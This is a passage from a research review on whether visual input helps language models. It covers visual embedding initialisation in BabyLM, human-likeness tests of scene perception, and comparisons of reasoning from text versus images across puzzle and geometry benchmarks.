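Unlike Amariucai and Warstadt's models, these models had learned to use the pictures. Pairing captions with the wrong images typically cut the probability of the correct next token to about a quarter of its previous value. The standard model answered 47.4% of questions about pictures correctly with the right image and 42.9% with a wrong one, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. It could therefore answer many of the questions from their wording alone, but the right picture still helped. A model can evidently learn to use pictures to describe scenes without clearly improving its grammar.

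Hotta and colleagues suggest that pictures will help with grammar only if a model can connect parts of a sentence with the objects and events they describe. A single vector for the whole image makes that difficult. They also tried using 16 vectors for different parts of the image, and that model scored 70.47% on BLiMP, compared with 70.60% for a comparable model with one vector. Each score comes from a single run, and a model given more detail may still not link it to the right words.

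### Giving words a visual start

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, avoided the problem with captions by using images only before training began. A model normally starts with random embeddings and adjusts them as it learns from text. Bylinina instead took every image region that people had labelled with a given word, such as all the bananas in a collection of photographs, and converted each region into a vector with an image encoder. The word's starting embedding was the average of these vectors:

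e(w) = (1/n) Σ f(r_i)

Here r_1 to r_n are the regions labelled with the word w, and f is the image encoder. Bylinina rescaled the averages to be similar in size to the random embeddings. Words without labelled regions kept their random embeddings. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text, with no images or captions, in the same way as a text-only model. The image encoders had trained without text, so they could not have passed on knowledge from captions.

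Bylinina tested nine configurations, combining three image encoders with three vocabulary sizes. The visual start had no consistent effect on BLiMP, but it raised COMPS scores in all nine, by an average of 1.30 percentage points. COMPS tests knowledge of objects' properties by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, such as one that gives a property to an object that has it and one that gives it to an object that doesn't.

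The nine models shared three text-only baselines, one for each vocabulary. If a baseline happened to do badly, all three models compared with it would seem to have gained. All nine comparisons were therefore more likely to come out positive by chance than the 1 in 512 expected if they were independent. This makes Bylinina's repeated runs important. With one encoder and one vocabulary, three further pairs of models gave gains of 1.46, 1.05 and 0.77 points, so the benefit seems real, though small.

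Bylinina built a test of 7,416 items about colour, material, size and shape. One item compares "A cucumber is green" with "A dune is green". The models with a visual start scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher than the text-only models, and their advantage was largest for colour. One would expect sight to help with colour. But in the one pair of models for which Bylinina gives a breakdown, the text-only model was weaker on size and shape than on colour, and a visual start helped less with size and shape. Even with a visual start, the model got only 64% of the colour items right, where guessing would give 50%.

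If images caused the gain, it should be largest for words that had images. But when Bylinina adjusted for word frequency, the gains were almost equal, at 1.2 points for pairs of nouns that both had a visual start and 1.0 for other pairs. Before the adjustment, they were about 3 points and 1 point. The adjustment matters because the words that people label in photographs are mostly common ones, and a model gets more chances to learn common words. In the two most frequent groups of words, 726 pairs had images for both nouns and only 3 did not.

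The words without images were also a flawed comparison group. Many words consist of several tokens, and 76% of the nouns classed as having no images contained a token with a visual start. Those tokens could have spread the benefit to the comparison group, or the benefit might not depend on a word's own images.

Bylinina tried to settle this by generating images for 1,155 rarer words. The new images did not improve the scores for object properties, but they were too alike to be a fair test. The vectors for different words had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.002 for real photographs, apparently because of the image generator's style, so the model received almost the same starting embedding for words with very different meanings. A more useful experiment might give each word the image-based starting embedding of a different word. If the scores still rose, the benefit would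 not come from what the word's referent looks like.

The visual start still had some effect on the embeddings at the end of training. They were nearly at right angles to their starting values, but the similarities among them correlated at 0.31 with those among the original image vectors, compared with 0.10 in the text-only model. For a large set of concrete nouns, these correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.02 once Bylinina subtracted what all the vectors had in common, so the effect is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

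### Whether grammar is the right test

Bylinina argues that standard tests miss most of what pictures contribute because they mainly test abstract grammar. Knowing what a casserole looks like doesn't help a model choose between "disgust" and "disgusts" in a sentence about casseroles. The sentences in BLiMP also have little to do with the scenes in which children learn to speak. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for having little variety in structure and often implausible meanings, because a program generated them from templates. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but reply that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so a preference for one still reflects grammar. This is a good defence of BLiMP as a grammar test, but it doesn't make the test better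 at detecting what a model has learned from pictures.

Bylinina's results on BLiMP support the argument only weakly. On average, a visual start raised scores by 0.8 points when the two sentences in a pair differed in a concrete word and lowered them by 0.8 when they differed in an abstract one. But across 54 types of item, the correlation between concreteness and the gain was 0.20.

Pictures may also help in ways that neither kind of test detects. After training, Bylinina hid words in new text and measured how well the models predicted them. A visual start helped with function words such as "every" and "three", which can have visual starts because they occur in the labels for image regions. It helped more with these words than with concrete nouns, which doesn't fit well with the idea that sight mainly teaches what things look like. Function words are extremely common, so frequency may be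 part of the explanation here too.

The competition's human-likeness score also rose, from 0.61 for the text-only model to 7.74 with a visual start, and then to 12.19 with the generated images, the highest of any entry at the time. Those images had not improved the model's knowledge of object properties, so it is doubtful that the score reflects what the model learned about the visible world. Bylinina warns that the score depends largely on one component, which compares the order in which models and children learn words.

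Testing object properties also moves away from the question BabyLM's organisers asked, which was why children need so few words to learn a language. Much of what children learn is grammar, and a model that knows cucumbers are green has not necessarily learned to form a sentence from less text. Bylinina argues that such knowledge is part of knowing a language because it governs how people use words. That seems right for vocabulary, and it fits the improvements that Zhuang and colleagues found in judging how words are related, but it doesn't explain the gap in learning grammar.

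Captioned photographs may also be a poor substitute for what children see. A caption describes its picture, but a parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at the dog. Researchers have recorded video from children's point of view, but Amariucai and Warstadt estimate that there is too little of it to model more than the first month of development. According to Zhuang and colleagues, a model trained on such recordings learned to match words with objects in the same child's videos, but had only modest success with other pictures.

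## Testing whether models that see perceive scenes as people do

People can look at a photograph of a kitchen and tell at once what is in it, where they could sit and which plate is about to fall. Several teams have tested whether vision-language models can do the same. The results show how human-like a model's sight is, but they can't show how much sight adds to a language model, because a text-only model can take such a test only if someone describes the picture to it.

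One simple control is to remove the picture. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra 522 questions about photographs and videos. It answered 53.6% of them correctly, but only 6.6% when given the questions alone. A stronger control would be to give a text-only model a good description of each picture. Du and colleagues' work on odd-one-out judgments suggests that descriptions would help, but the teams that studied scenes did not test such a model. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, came closest, by giving six vision-language models and 800 people written descriptions in place of photographs.

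### Block towers, colliding balls and an astronaut

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) used tests from psychology in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025). The tests cover three abilities that come easily to people and that earlier neural networks lacked: predicting how objects will behave, reasoning about causes, and working out what others want. The researchers gave pictures and questions to five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, and compared their answers with people's.

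One set of photographs showed towers of two to four wooden blocks, and the models had to judge whether each tower was stable. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, and no other model reliably beat chance. People were right only 65.6% of the time, so a model that was always right would not be judging towers as people do. The researchers therefore also measured how well each model's answers predicted people's.

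They did the same for two tests of causal reasoning. In one, the models rated from 0 to 100 how responsible a given block was for keeping the rest of a tower up. The other showed two balls, with arrows for their paths. The models rated whether ball B went through a gate, and whether it would have done so if ball A had not been there. The figures below are shares of variation explained (R²):

| Judgment | Most human-like model | That model and people | People and each other |
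|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower is stable | GPT-4V | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| How responsible a block is | GPT-4V | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Whether ball B went through the gate | Fuyu-8B | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Whether it would have without ball A | Fuyu-8B | 0.19 | 0.70 |

The test of preferences used drawings of an astronaut who crossed different kinds of ground to collect packages. If the astronaut makes a detour around one kind of ground, that ground is probably hard to cross. No model's ratings of how hard each kind was to cross explained more than 4% of the variation in people's average ratings. The models came closest to people when predicting how many blocks would fall if someone removed one. GPT-4V and Fuyu-8B, a small open model, did nearly as well as people, though GPT-4V's answers differed significantly from the average person's.

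The researchers also asked simple questions about each picture, and the answers help to explain some of the failures. GPT-4V could name the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, so it had seen the blocks even though it judged their stability poorly. The causal tests used larger towers, of 6 to 19 blocks, and even the model that counted best, Claude 3, was off by more than one block on average. Some answers didn't seem to depend on the picture. Fuyu-8B called a white background pink, probably because the question mentioned a pink gate, and Claude 3 rated every block's responsibility at 100.

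### What a scene implies

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Guo and colleagues tested 25 newer ones on similar abilities, using new questions about real photographs and videos. The answers are never directly visible, but people can infer them from what they see. Elorian, one of the companies that built the test, gives some examples in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). In one, the models had to say which way the wind was blowing in a photograph of a striped flag. It was blowing towards the camera, but GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all said right to left on each of three attempts. In another, they had to say whether two more books would fit on a library shelf. The shelf had gaps, but all three models said no.

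Twenty people answered the same questions in their own words, as the models did. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Kind of question | People | GPT-6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came before, what comes next, and why | 97.0 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| What fits, what is in reach, what is hidden | 94.9 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 37.5 |
| What people intend, and how they relate | 89.1 | 46.1 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
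| Patterns and consequences | 89.2 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 48.4 |
| All questions | 93.1 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 41.6 |

The gap is large but shrinking quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, well below GPT-6-Astra, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, about half Opus 5.5's score. Social questions were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models, so the weakness that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found in judging preferences remains. But the two studies used different questions, and we can't tell from them how a current model would do with the astronaut.

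The human score is probably higher than it would be for scenes in general. The researchers kept a question only if three reviewers in turn approved it, and they dropped 85% of the initial 3,466. This removed ambiguous questions, but also questions on which people disagree. Some of the remaining answers are also open to dispute. One question asks whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew, and the official answer is crew, because the access panels are open. Guo and colleagues treat the results on emotions, intentions and beliefs as a measure of agreement with their annotators, whose backgrounds may be too similar to represent people everywhere.

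### Easy questions, asked more than once

Leading models do much better when the answer is in plain view. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, some in text and some with pictures. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

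The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could also check whether a model was consistently right across variants and repeated tries. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model that Guo and colleagues tested.

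A small error rate is enough to produce a drop of about the size seen here, from about 97% to 86%, so the drop may not be a separate weakness. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four questions in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A person who made careless slips at the same rate would show the same drop. Consistency matters to anyone relying on a model, but to say that inconsistency makes models unlike people, we would need to know how consistent people are on the same questions.

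Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but this figure depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. If those models made most of their mistakes on pictures, the test would contain more hard visual questions than hard text questions. The figure does show that newer models still make these visual mistakes.

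Leading models can score almost perfectly or very poorly, depending on which easy questions a researcher picks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of 85 items, including counting the loops in a tangle and the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. These models are a little older than the best ones in Kelly and colleagues' test, but GPT-6-Astra's 53.6% on what scenes imply is also far below 96%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions in seven categories of perception, also finds consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. None of these tests is a random sample of what people do with their eyes, so no single score measures how far models are from human sight.

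### What a person could do in the scene

Rosenberg and colleagues asked questions that mostly have no correct answer. They used 40 unpublished photographs of ordinary places, so no model could have trained on them. For each photograph, people and 18 models did 15 tasks in five groups: general knowledge (such as naming the objects), affordances (the actions a place makes possible), sensations other than sight, feelings, and what might happen next. The study had 2,043 human participants and collected ten human answers to each task for each photograph.

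To compare the answers, the researchers turned them into embeddings and calculated

score = (d − L) / (U − L)

where d is the typical distance between the models' answers and people's. L is the distance between one person's answer and the average of the others' for the same photograph, and U is a high estimate of the distance between answers about different photographs. If L is 0.3, U is 0.8 and a model's distance is 0.4, the model scores 0.2. A score of 0 means that a model is as close to people as they are to each other, and a score of 1 means that its answer might as well be about another place. This is a noise ceiling turned upside down, with the best result at the bottom.

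Given the same instructions as people, the models scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, where lower scores are closer to people. They did about as well on feelings and on what might happen next, but scored roughly 0.17 higher on affordances. The three affordance tasks were to list things one might do in the place, tell a blind person how to walk through it, and say where one could sit. The models were almost as far from people on sounds, smells and touch as they were on affordances. Better instructions helped with sensations, feelings and predictions, but not with affordances.

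A model can score low on this scale without understanding the scene. If it gives the most typical answer every time, it can be closer to the average person than most people are, which puts its score below 0. Scores were below 0 in 55% of the results for predictions and 41% for feelings, but only 14% for affordances. Directions for walking through a room have to fit that room, while a bland prediction of how a street might look in five minutes would fit many streets. The models may therefore seem more human-like on some tasks partly because generic answers do well on them. A good answer can also score high, for example when a model suggests a suitable seat that nobody else mentioned.

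Rosenberg and colleagues also report that newer models were better at sensations and feelings but no better at affordances. The evidence for this is thin. The estimated improvement was 0.043 for sensations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07) and 0.02 for affordances (−0.002 to 0.06). These intervals overlap so much that the two could easily have improved at the same rate. In a later experiment, the newest model from each of six companies averaged 0.16 on walking and sitting, compared with about 0.35 for all 18 models on the three affordance tasks. Either the newest models are better at affordances, or much of the gap comes from the third task, listing possible actions. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old.

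The researchers conclude that some of what people see in a place may depend on having physically moved through places, as those who think models need a body would expect. They found some support for this: telling the models that they were standing where the camera was made their answers more human-like, though the average effect was only 0.007. They also searched 24 million image captions and found that words related to possible actions rarely occurred in sentences addressed to "you", whereas such sentences were common on a how-to website. But how-to articles address the reader by design, and language models train on vast amounts of instructions as well as captions.

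The study gives only weak support to the argument for a body, because none of the models it tested had one. Reporting bias would explain the results equally well, since people seldom write down what is obvious. Progress on sensations also weakens the argument, because newer models describe sounds and smells more as people do even though they cannot hear or smell. If more or better training can narrow that gap, it might narrow the gap in affordances too.

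### Passing for a person

Another way to measure human-likeness is to ask people whether an answer came from a person. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems and had 1,916 people judge the answers. The three language tasks were captioning pictures, associating words and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, naming three things in it, and moving one's eyes over it. A preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the details.

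The score is the average of two percentages, the share of human answers that judges correctly called human and the share of AI answers that they correctly called AI. It would be 50% if the AI imitated people perfectly. Judges did only a little better than guessing on every task, scoring 58% for colours and objects, about 57% for eye movements, 57% for captions and conversation, and 53% for word associations.

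This is weaker evidence about vision-language models than it seems. The best imitators in the vision tasks were older, specialised systems, such as the object detector Detectron, rather than models that converse about pictures. The eye-movement result is also better evidence about the judges than about the models. When the researchers laid a set of eye movements over the wrong picture, judges were right only half the time, so they evidently couldn't tell what natural eye movements look like.

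Even where people can judge, a system may fool them without behaving as people do. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell human captions from AI captions. It scored 78% without seeing the pictures, while people scored 57%, so the AI captions differed from human ones in ways that people had missed. When the classifier was trained on as few examples as the judges had received, it did worse than they did. The conversation results are also out of date. Judges who could question GPT-3.5 live identified it every time, but UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that people judged GPT-4.5 human in 73% of live text chats when it was instructed to play a suitable character.

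In the study, captioning models that scored higher on standard measures of caption quality did not always imitate people better. GIT outscored BLIP, for example, but BLIP's captions more often passed as human. In another example, GPT-4 described a picture accurately but, unlike people, did not mention what made it striking.

This difference is hard to detect with tests that people find easy, because they make so few mistakes. People got about 7% of Guo and colleagues' 522 questions wrong, or roughly 36. GPT-6-Astra got 46% of all the questions wrong, so it would miss about 17 of those 36 even if its difficulties were unrelated to people's. Only a much higher number would suggest that the same things are hard for both. Block towers are better suited to this comparison, since people misjudge a third of them.

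The models do make the same mistakes as one another. When five or more models failed the same question in Guo and colleagues' study, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. Chlapanis and colleagues found something similar with abstract words. Shared training data or similar vision encoders might explain why models make the same visual mistakes, but Guo and colleagues' study doesn't show which.

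### Where the errors arise

A vision-language model can go wrong because the vision encoder fails to register a detail, the connector loses it, or the language model receives it but doesn't use it. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attribute 53% to perception, such as mistaking an object or the direction it faces; 41% to inferring what the picture doesn't show; and 5% to faulty logic.

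The boundary between the first two groups is not clear-cut. In about half of the second group, or 21% of all the errors, the model missed a decisive clue that was visible in the picture. If these count as failures to see, perception accounts for 74% of the errors, close to the 73% in Kelly and colleagues' test. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the clue never reached the language model or reached it and had no effect.

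Extra reasoning helps less than one would expect if the models' mistakes came from faulty logic. Kelly and colleagues found that it improved answers about pictures far less than answers about text and symbols. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-6-Astra correctly answered 22% of the questions about what is within reach at both the medium and maximum levels of reasoning, though it improved on some other kinds of question.

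Models improve more when they can look at the picture again. Guo and colleagues ran four combinations of model and software that let the model work in many steps and inspect the picture more closely. Across the four, errors fell from 944 to 759. Missed clues fell by 29% and mistaken objects by 19%, so the pictures contained information that the models had not used at first. Seeing more of a video had a similar effect. GPT-6-Astra scored 17.9 points higher with up to 500 frames than with 10. But models still mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space almost as often, in 101 cases compared with 102 before. Enlarging a photograph adds no information about depth, yet people can usually judge depth from the same photograph.

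The models with these tools also had far more time to reason. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, but it typically took 72 steps to answer a question. We therefore can't credit the improvement to closer looking alone, although the pattern of errors suggests that it played a large part.

To test the role of the vision encoder, Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the photographs with written descriptions. One of them wrote the descriptions, which gave distances and positions, such as an altar about 25 metres ahead and up two shallow steps. Six vision-language models then did the walking and sitting tasks from the descriptions alone. Their answers became slightly less human-like, with the average score rising from 0.16 with the photographs to 0.22 with the descriptions, which suggests that the encoder was not the only problem. People who received the same descriptions scored 0.11,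 so the text contained much of what they needed.

The researchers conclude that the encoder isn't the problem. A safer conclusion is that it isn't the only problem, because a model can have a weak encoder and also make poor use of the information it receives. The descriptions were not a full substitute for the photographs. People who read them scored only 0.04 on sitting but 0.18 on walking, so their directions differed noticeably from those of people who had seen the place. Still, the models did worse than people given the same text, which a better encoder could not fix.

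Different errors therefore seem to have different causes. When a model miscounts mugs or misses a gap on a shelf, the detail was probably lost before the language model could reason about it. When it gives directions that no person would give, the language model seems to contribute to the error too. Errors about depth could be of either kind. An encoder may learn little about which of two objects is nearer from matching pictures with captions, but GPT-4V's trouble with block towers shows that a model can identify the objects in a picture and still misjudge how they will behave.

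None of these experiments shows whether errors arise in the encoder or the connector. To find out, researchers could train two probes to tell which of two objects is nearer, one on the encoder's vectors and the other on the connector's output vectors. If only the first succeeded, the connector would be losing the information. If both succeeded and the model still answered wrongly, the error would arise in the language model. Outsiders can run this test on open models but not on GPT-6-Astra or Claude, because they can't access those models' internal vectors.

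## Testing whether vision improves reasoning

People often sketch a problem that is hard to follow in words. If vision-language models reason as people do, pictures should help them too. Some researchers test this by giving one model the same problem in words and as a picture. This shows which version the model handles better, but not whether learning from pictures has changed how it reasons. To find that out, others give the problem in words alone to two models that differ only in whether they were trained on pictures.

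### Exams with and without pictures

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's results on 34 exams and other tests with and without vision. The results were the same on 25 of them, better with vision on seven and worse on two. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, vision raised the score from 157 (62nd percentile) to 163 (80th percentile). But the score on the verbal part, where pictures shouldn't matter, also rose, from 165 to 169. In one US school mathematics competition, the score rose from 48 to 60 out of 150, while in an easier one it fell from 36 to 30. Chance probably accounts for much of the difference between the scores with and without vision.

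The exams were also a weak test of vision. OpenAI supplied images only for questions that required them, so in an exam with few pictures the two versions of GPT-4 received almost the same input. OpenAI also withheld the details of GPT-4's training, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of training on images from the effect of receiving them during the exam.

On Brazil's university admission exam, 43% of the mathematics questions require images. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) reports that GPT-4 with vision scored 54.55% in mathematics on the 2023 exam without the images, 65.91% with them and 75.00% with captions in their place. These percentages fit a total of 44 questions, so the gap between captions and images would be only four questions. On the 2022 exam, the model scored 61.36% with either images or captions. It therefore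 did at least as well with captions as with images, though a caption may partly interpret the diagram for the model.

### Coloured grids as digits and as pictures

Puzzles that people solve by looking are a better test. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, uses grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced 480 easier puzzles about 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

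People see the grids as pictures, but researchers usually give models rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. If 0 stands for black and 2 for red, a red dot in the middle of a 3-by-3 black grid becomes [0, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0], [0, 0, 0]. With three guesses per puzzle, people solved 91% of ConceptARC. GPT-4 solved 33% from the digits, even with detailed instructions and a worked example.

People saw the puzzles as pictures, but GPT-4 received them as digits. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) therefore tested GPT-4V on pictures of the 48 simplest puzzles. People solved 95% of these, GPT-4 solved 69% from digits, and GPT-4V solved at most 25% from pictures. Giving the model the same input as people made its accuracy much less like theirs. Part of the problem was that GPT-4V could not reliably turn a picture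 of a grid into text, so the researchers accepted a description of the answer in words.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 puzzles to three later models that reason step by step before they answer. They also tested the models with access to Python, which let them write programs to analyse the grids. These are the percentages solved in a single attempt:

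| Solver | Digits | Picture | Digits, with Python | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

When the puzzles were presented as digits, o3 did better than people. It failed almost every puzzle presented as a picture unless it could use image-processing software, and all three models often got the size of the grid wrong in the pictures.

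Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 answered correctly from digits, about 27% of its rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them in a way the designers didn't intend. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of people's rules. In one puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for the examples, but it would not occur to someone looking at red and blue shapes, because the colours have no numerical order. With digits, the models' scores were more human-like, but the models could also reason in ways that people looking at the pictures could not.

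Scores from pictures, by contrast, understate how well the models find rules. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the picture puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

People may reason better from pictures and models from text, but the claim about people is untested for these puzzles. It is plausible, since most of us would probably struggle to find a pattern in 900 digits. But as Beger and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has given people the digits, and people might then use numerical shortcuts too. Rosenberg and colleagues did give people written descriptions in place of photographs, but they asked about seats and routes, not puzzles.

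Models may also have seen the ConceptARC puzzles in training, because the puzzles have been public since 2023. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and gave them to open models as digits. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, so memory can't explain all of the earlier success. It scored 83% on puzzles about finding the centre but 33% on those about counting. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of puzzles. A solver that has found a puzzle's rule should rarely get only some of the grids right, unless it makes slips in applying the rule. The study has no human scores, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent.

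### Matching problems in text and pictures

In *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on number puzzles laid out like crosswords, where a missing number can belong to both a horizontal and a vertical equation. The models received each puzzle as a picture, as a text table or as both, and people had checked that the versions contained the same information. Qwen3.5-Plus completed 92.8% of the 250 puzzles from text and 12.4% from pictures. With both, it completed 74.8%, which is 18 percentage points lower than with text alone, even though the picture added no information.

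Pictures should help more with geometry than with arithmetic. In *MIRROR*, Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on about 2,000 geometry problems in three versions. The model solved 29.6% when given a full written statement, 10.5% when given a diagram with a brief question, and 26.8% when given both the full statement and the diagram.

Text was better on average, but the diagram was the most successful version for 38% of the problems. In one of these, the model had to find the smallest total distance from a point P to four fixed points, A, B, C and D. PA + PC can't be less than AC, and PB + PD can't be less than BD, so the total is smallest when P is where the lines AC and BD cross. That total is 3√2 + 2√5, or about 8.71. The model got this answer with the diagram, but from text alone it tried one position after another and estimated 8.74. A diagram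 can help a person in the same way, by making the crossing lines obvious.

Ye and colleagues kept only problems on which the model almost always failed with exactly one of the two basic versions, text or diagram. This selection was bound to make different results for the two versions common, so the 38% is not an estimate for geometry in general.

Pictures help more reliably when a problem needs little reasoning. In *NoReGeo* (2026), a test of geometry without long calculations, models given text and a full diagram did better than models given text alone on nearly every type of question. On one set of questions about circles, Qwen2.5 scored 0% with text, while its vision-language version scored 99% when given the diagram. In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues found that pictures contributed less as university-level mathematics problems became harder. A model seems to benefit much more from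 a diagram when it can read the answer off it than when it must also reason through many steps.

### Why reasoning from pictures goes wrong

Models make many errors in reading images, but Xu and colleagues argue that misreading is not the main problem in their number puzzles. The models made few mistakes when asked only to copy the puzzle into a table, and they did much worse on numbers that took more steps to work out. From pictures, Qwen3.5-27B found 42.3% of the numbers that took one step but only 5.9% of those that took four or more.

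The evidence from copying is better than the evidence from the number of steps, because mistakes add up over several steps whether they come from seeing or from reasoning. A number at the end of a long chain also depends on more of the puzzle, so the model has more chances to misread something.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) separates reading from reasoning more cleanly by testing models on the original text of a mathematics problem, an image of the problem, and the text that the model itself extracts from the image. If a model does as well with its own transcription as with the original, but worse when it answers directly from the image, it can read the problem but reasons less well from the image than from text. All the models did worse with images. The paper's explanation is that developers have trained visual vectors to match the meaning of text, but not necessarily to trigger the same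 reasoning.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models were much less likely to work through a problem step by step when it was shown as an image instead of text. Their scores dropped by over 60 points on some mathematics tests, but modestly on questions that mainly required knowledge. The researchers then briefly trained the models on the images paired with reasoning that models had written for the text versions. After this training, the models scored at least as well on images as on text. At least for printed problems, the weakness looks more like a habit from training than a limit on what a model can do with visual information.

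Xu and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,000 pictures of puzzles. The share of puzzles it completed rose from 3.2% to 50.4% when it received pictures, and from 44.0% to 76.4% when it received text, although the training included no text versions of the puzzles. The model may simply have learned a better method for solving the puzzles, because the training examples included worked solutions written in words. The improvement on text therefore isn't clear evidence that visual experience improves reasoning in words.

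Most models still do better with text, but the size of the difference varies widely. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports an average gap of 10.1 points for models that reason before answering, smaller than for models that don't. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), NEO-9B-SFT scored 31.0 points lower when text was turned into an image, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored only 0.3 points lower. The two models are similar in size, so the difference must come more from how their developers designed and trained them.

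### Counting shapes from coordinates

In all these comparisons, the model gets a picture. But someone who has seen many triangles can also imagine one from a description. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested whether visual training gives a language model a similar ability.

They call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about a picture but handles plain text just as a text-only model does. A strongly multimodal model also represents text in a way that reflects what it learned from images, which makes it better at text problems that have a visual structure. This definition is stricter than Mickus and colleagues' definition of strong grounding, because the change in how the model handles text also has to be useful.

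In their task, a short program draws rectangles and trapeziums (four-sided shapes with only one pair of parallel sides), and the model has to say how many there are of each. It receives either the program or the picture that the program draws. The program lists the sides of all the shapes in random order, as in this simplified example:

    line from (16, 0) to (14, 3)
    line from (4, 4) to (0, 2)
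    line from (12, 3) to (10, 0)
    line from (1, 0) to (5, 2)
    line from (10, 0) to (16, 0)
    line from (0, 2) to (1, 0)
    line from (14, 3) to (12, 3)
    line from (5, 2) to (4, 4)

One can solve this without a picture by matching up the endpoints. The line from (1, 0) ends at (5, 2), where another starts and leads to (4, 4), and so on back to (1, 0). This gives two closed shapes with four sides each. To tell them apart, one has to check the corners. From (5, 2), one side goes 4 left and 2 down, and the other goes 1 left and 2 up. The product of the horizontal steps plus the product of the vertical steps is (−4)(−1) + (−2)(2) = 0, so the corner is a right angle. The same sum at (16, 0) is (−6)(−2) + (0)(3) = 12, so that corner is not. The shapes are a rectangle and a trapezium, which is easy to see in the picture. The real problems have up to eight shapes and coordinates with two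 decimal places.

Singh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral NeMo with Pixtral, the vision-language model built from it. An answer counted as correct only if both numbers were right. Both vision-language models did well when given the pictures, but about as badly as their text-only counterparts when given the program. This was true whether they had to answer at once, received three solved examples, or could also reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helped the largest model find the total number of shapes, since it could follow the lines around each one, but it did not help with telling the shapes apart.

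The good results with pictures matter because they show that the vision-language models could recognise the shapes. LLaVA, however, was right only 6% of the time when given the picture, so comparing its 7% from text with the 9% scored by its text-only parent does not show whether visual skill carries over to text.

The researchers then looked for visual structure inside the models. They trained one set of probes to predict the number of rectangles or trapeziums from a model's vectors for the program, and another to match those vectors with the right picture out of 256, as represented by DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The probes did better than chance and better than with vectors from an untrained model, so the models had extracted something about the shapes from the text. But they worked about equally well for the text-only and vision-language models. The matching test gave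 the same result with ordinary photographs and captions, so the unusual task can't fully explain the similarity between the two kinds of model.

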